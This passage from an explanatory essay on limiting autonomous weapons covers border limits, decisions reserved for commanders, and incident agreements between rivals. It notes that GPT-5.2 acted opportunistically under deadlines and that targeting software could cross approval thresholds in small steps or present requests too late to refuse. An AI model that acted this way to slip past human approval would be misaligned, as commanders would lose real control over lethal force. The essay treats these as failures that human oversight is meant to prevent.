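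A limit on widening the fight would restrict the machines less. They could defend themselves and fire back at whatever was attacking them, but they could not cross the border, use a longer-range weapon or attack a new kind of target without a person's agreement. The corps commander would still find 21 recorded exchanges, but all in the same local fight. The main weakness is that 21 exchanges may kill a lot of people, and in RAND's game human deaths alone changed the crisis. The rule should therefore also require a person to step in as soon as the machines have probably killed someone in a place that had been quiet.

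GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines suggests that a pause should not end automatically at a fixed time. If both sides know that firing resumes at six o'clock, each has a reason to attack just before then. It would be safer to resume firing only when a commander decides to.

### Limits near borders

The drone would have caused no crisis if its orders had kept it five kilometres from the border. Such a limit is easy to write, and engineers can test it. But if the enemy spoofs the drone's satellite navigation, its calculated position may be wrong, so it needs a second way to check its position and an order to turn back when the two readings differ. As with the 500-metre rule around hospitals, the enemy will learn to shelter vehicles in the strip, but the limit is still worth having near the border of a nuclear power.

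Sacks considers a more aggressive use of a boundary, in which a country sets up a naval blockade of autonomous vessels and announces that they will attack anything that comes too close. He thinks this is most stable when the weapons reliably do what their owner says and the other side knows it. Otherwise, the vessels may ignore an intruder or attack too early, or the intruder may think the threat is a bluff.

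An automated tripwire, which makes machines fire when somebody crosses a line, could work at sea, where a ship can keep its distance. On land, refugees and lost patrols often cross boundaries. A tripwire also deliberately removes the human pause, so a mistake at the line leads directly to an attack. Holding an army's own machines back from a border is much safer than having them fire when somebody else crosses it.

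### Decisions only a person may make

An army could also reserve certain decisions for people, however fast the fighting becomes. The Senate committee's defense bill would do this for the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A corps would need a longer list, including strikes across the border, strikes on radars that may warn of nuclear attack, and attacks on the networks an enemy government uses to command its forces.

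These decisions should belong to the corps or above, because a colonel is unlikely to know which radars serve nuclear forces. They are also rare enough for a general to consider each one properly.

The list works only if the software recognises what is on it. A radar can serve two purposes without looking any different, so intelligence officers would have to name particular sites and keep the information current. The Minab strike, which relied on old data, shows how serious the consequences can be when they don't. Software could also cross a threshold in small steps, with each attack a little deeper than the last and none important enough to need approval. Tracking total attacks and distance, as well as judging each strike separately, would catch some of this.

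The general's approval would also mean little if refusing were no longer practical. If the division's plan depends on destroying a radar at four in the morning and the request arrives at ten to four, refusing means stopping an attack that thousands of soldiers have already begun. Planning software should therefore have to show every decision reserved for the general at the start, while the general can still choose another plan.

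### Agreements between rivals

An army acting alone has the least control over the enemy's machines. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement used notifications and shared information to make naval encounters less risky, though Horowitz thinks it helped only mildly. A new agreement might let a government quickly tell the other side that a drone had strayed, and give that side some reason to believe it.

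Rivals would find it hard to trust each other's claims about their drones. A government can count a rival's ships, but it cannot see how much autonomy a drone has, and the drone's owner can change that with a software update. A government that wanted to attack could also call its first strike a malfunction. Sharing the drone's records might help to prove that the strike was a malfunction, but would reveal how the drone works. Horowitz expects an agreement on such drones to work best in peacetime.

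Governments have found it easier to agree on broad principles. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. Neither contains rules that the two armies at the border could have followed in the first ten minutes.

More practical rules may not need a rival's consent at the start. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution had run a wargame about uncrewed ships and aircraft in the Pacific. Existing rules often cover only crewed craft or require things uncrewed craft cannot do, such as keeping human lookouts on duty. The participants concluded that the United States should lead in setting new safety rules even if China did not accept them. An army could do the same on land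 by publishing the distance its autonomous weapons will keep from a border and enforcing that limit.
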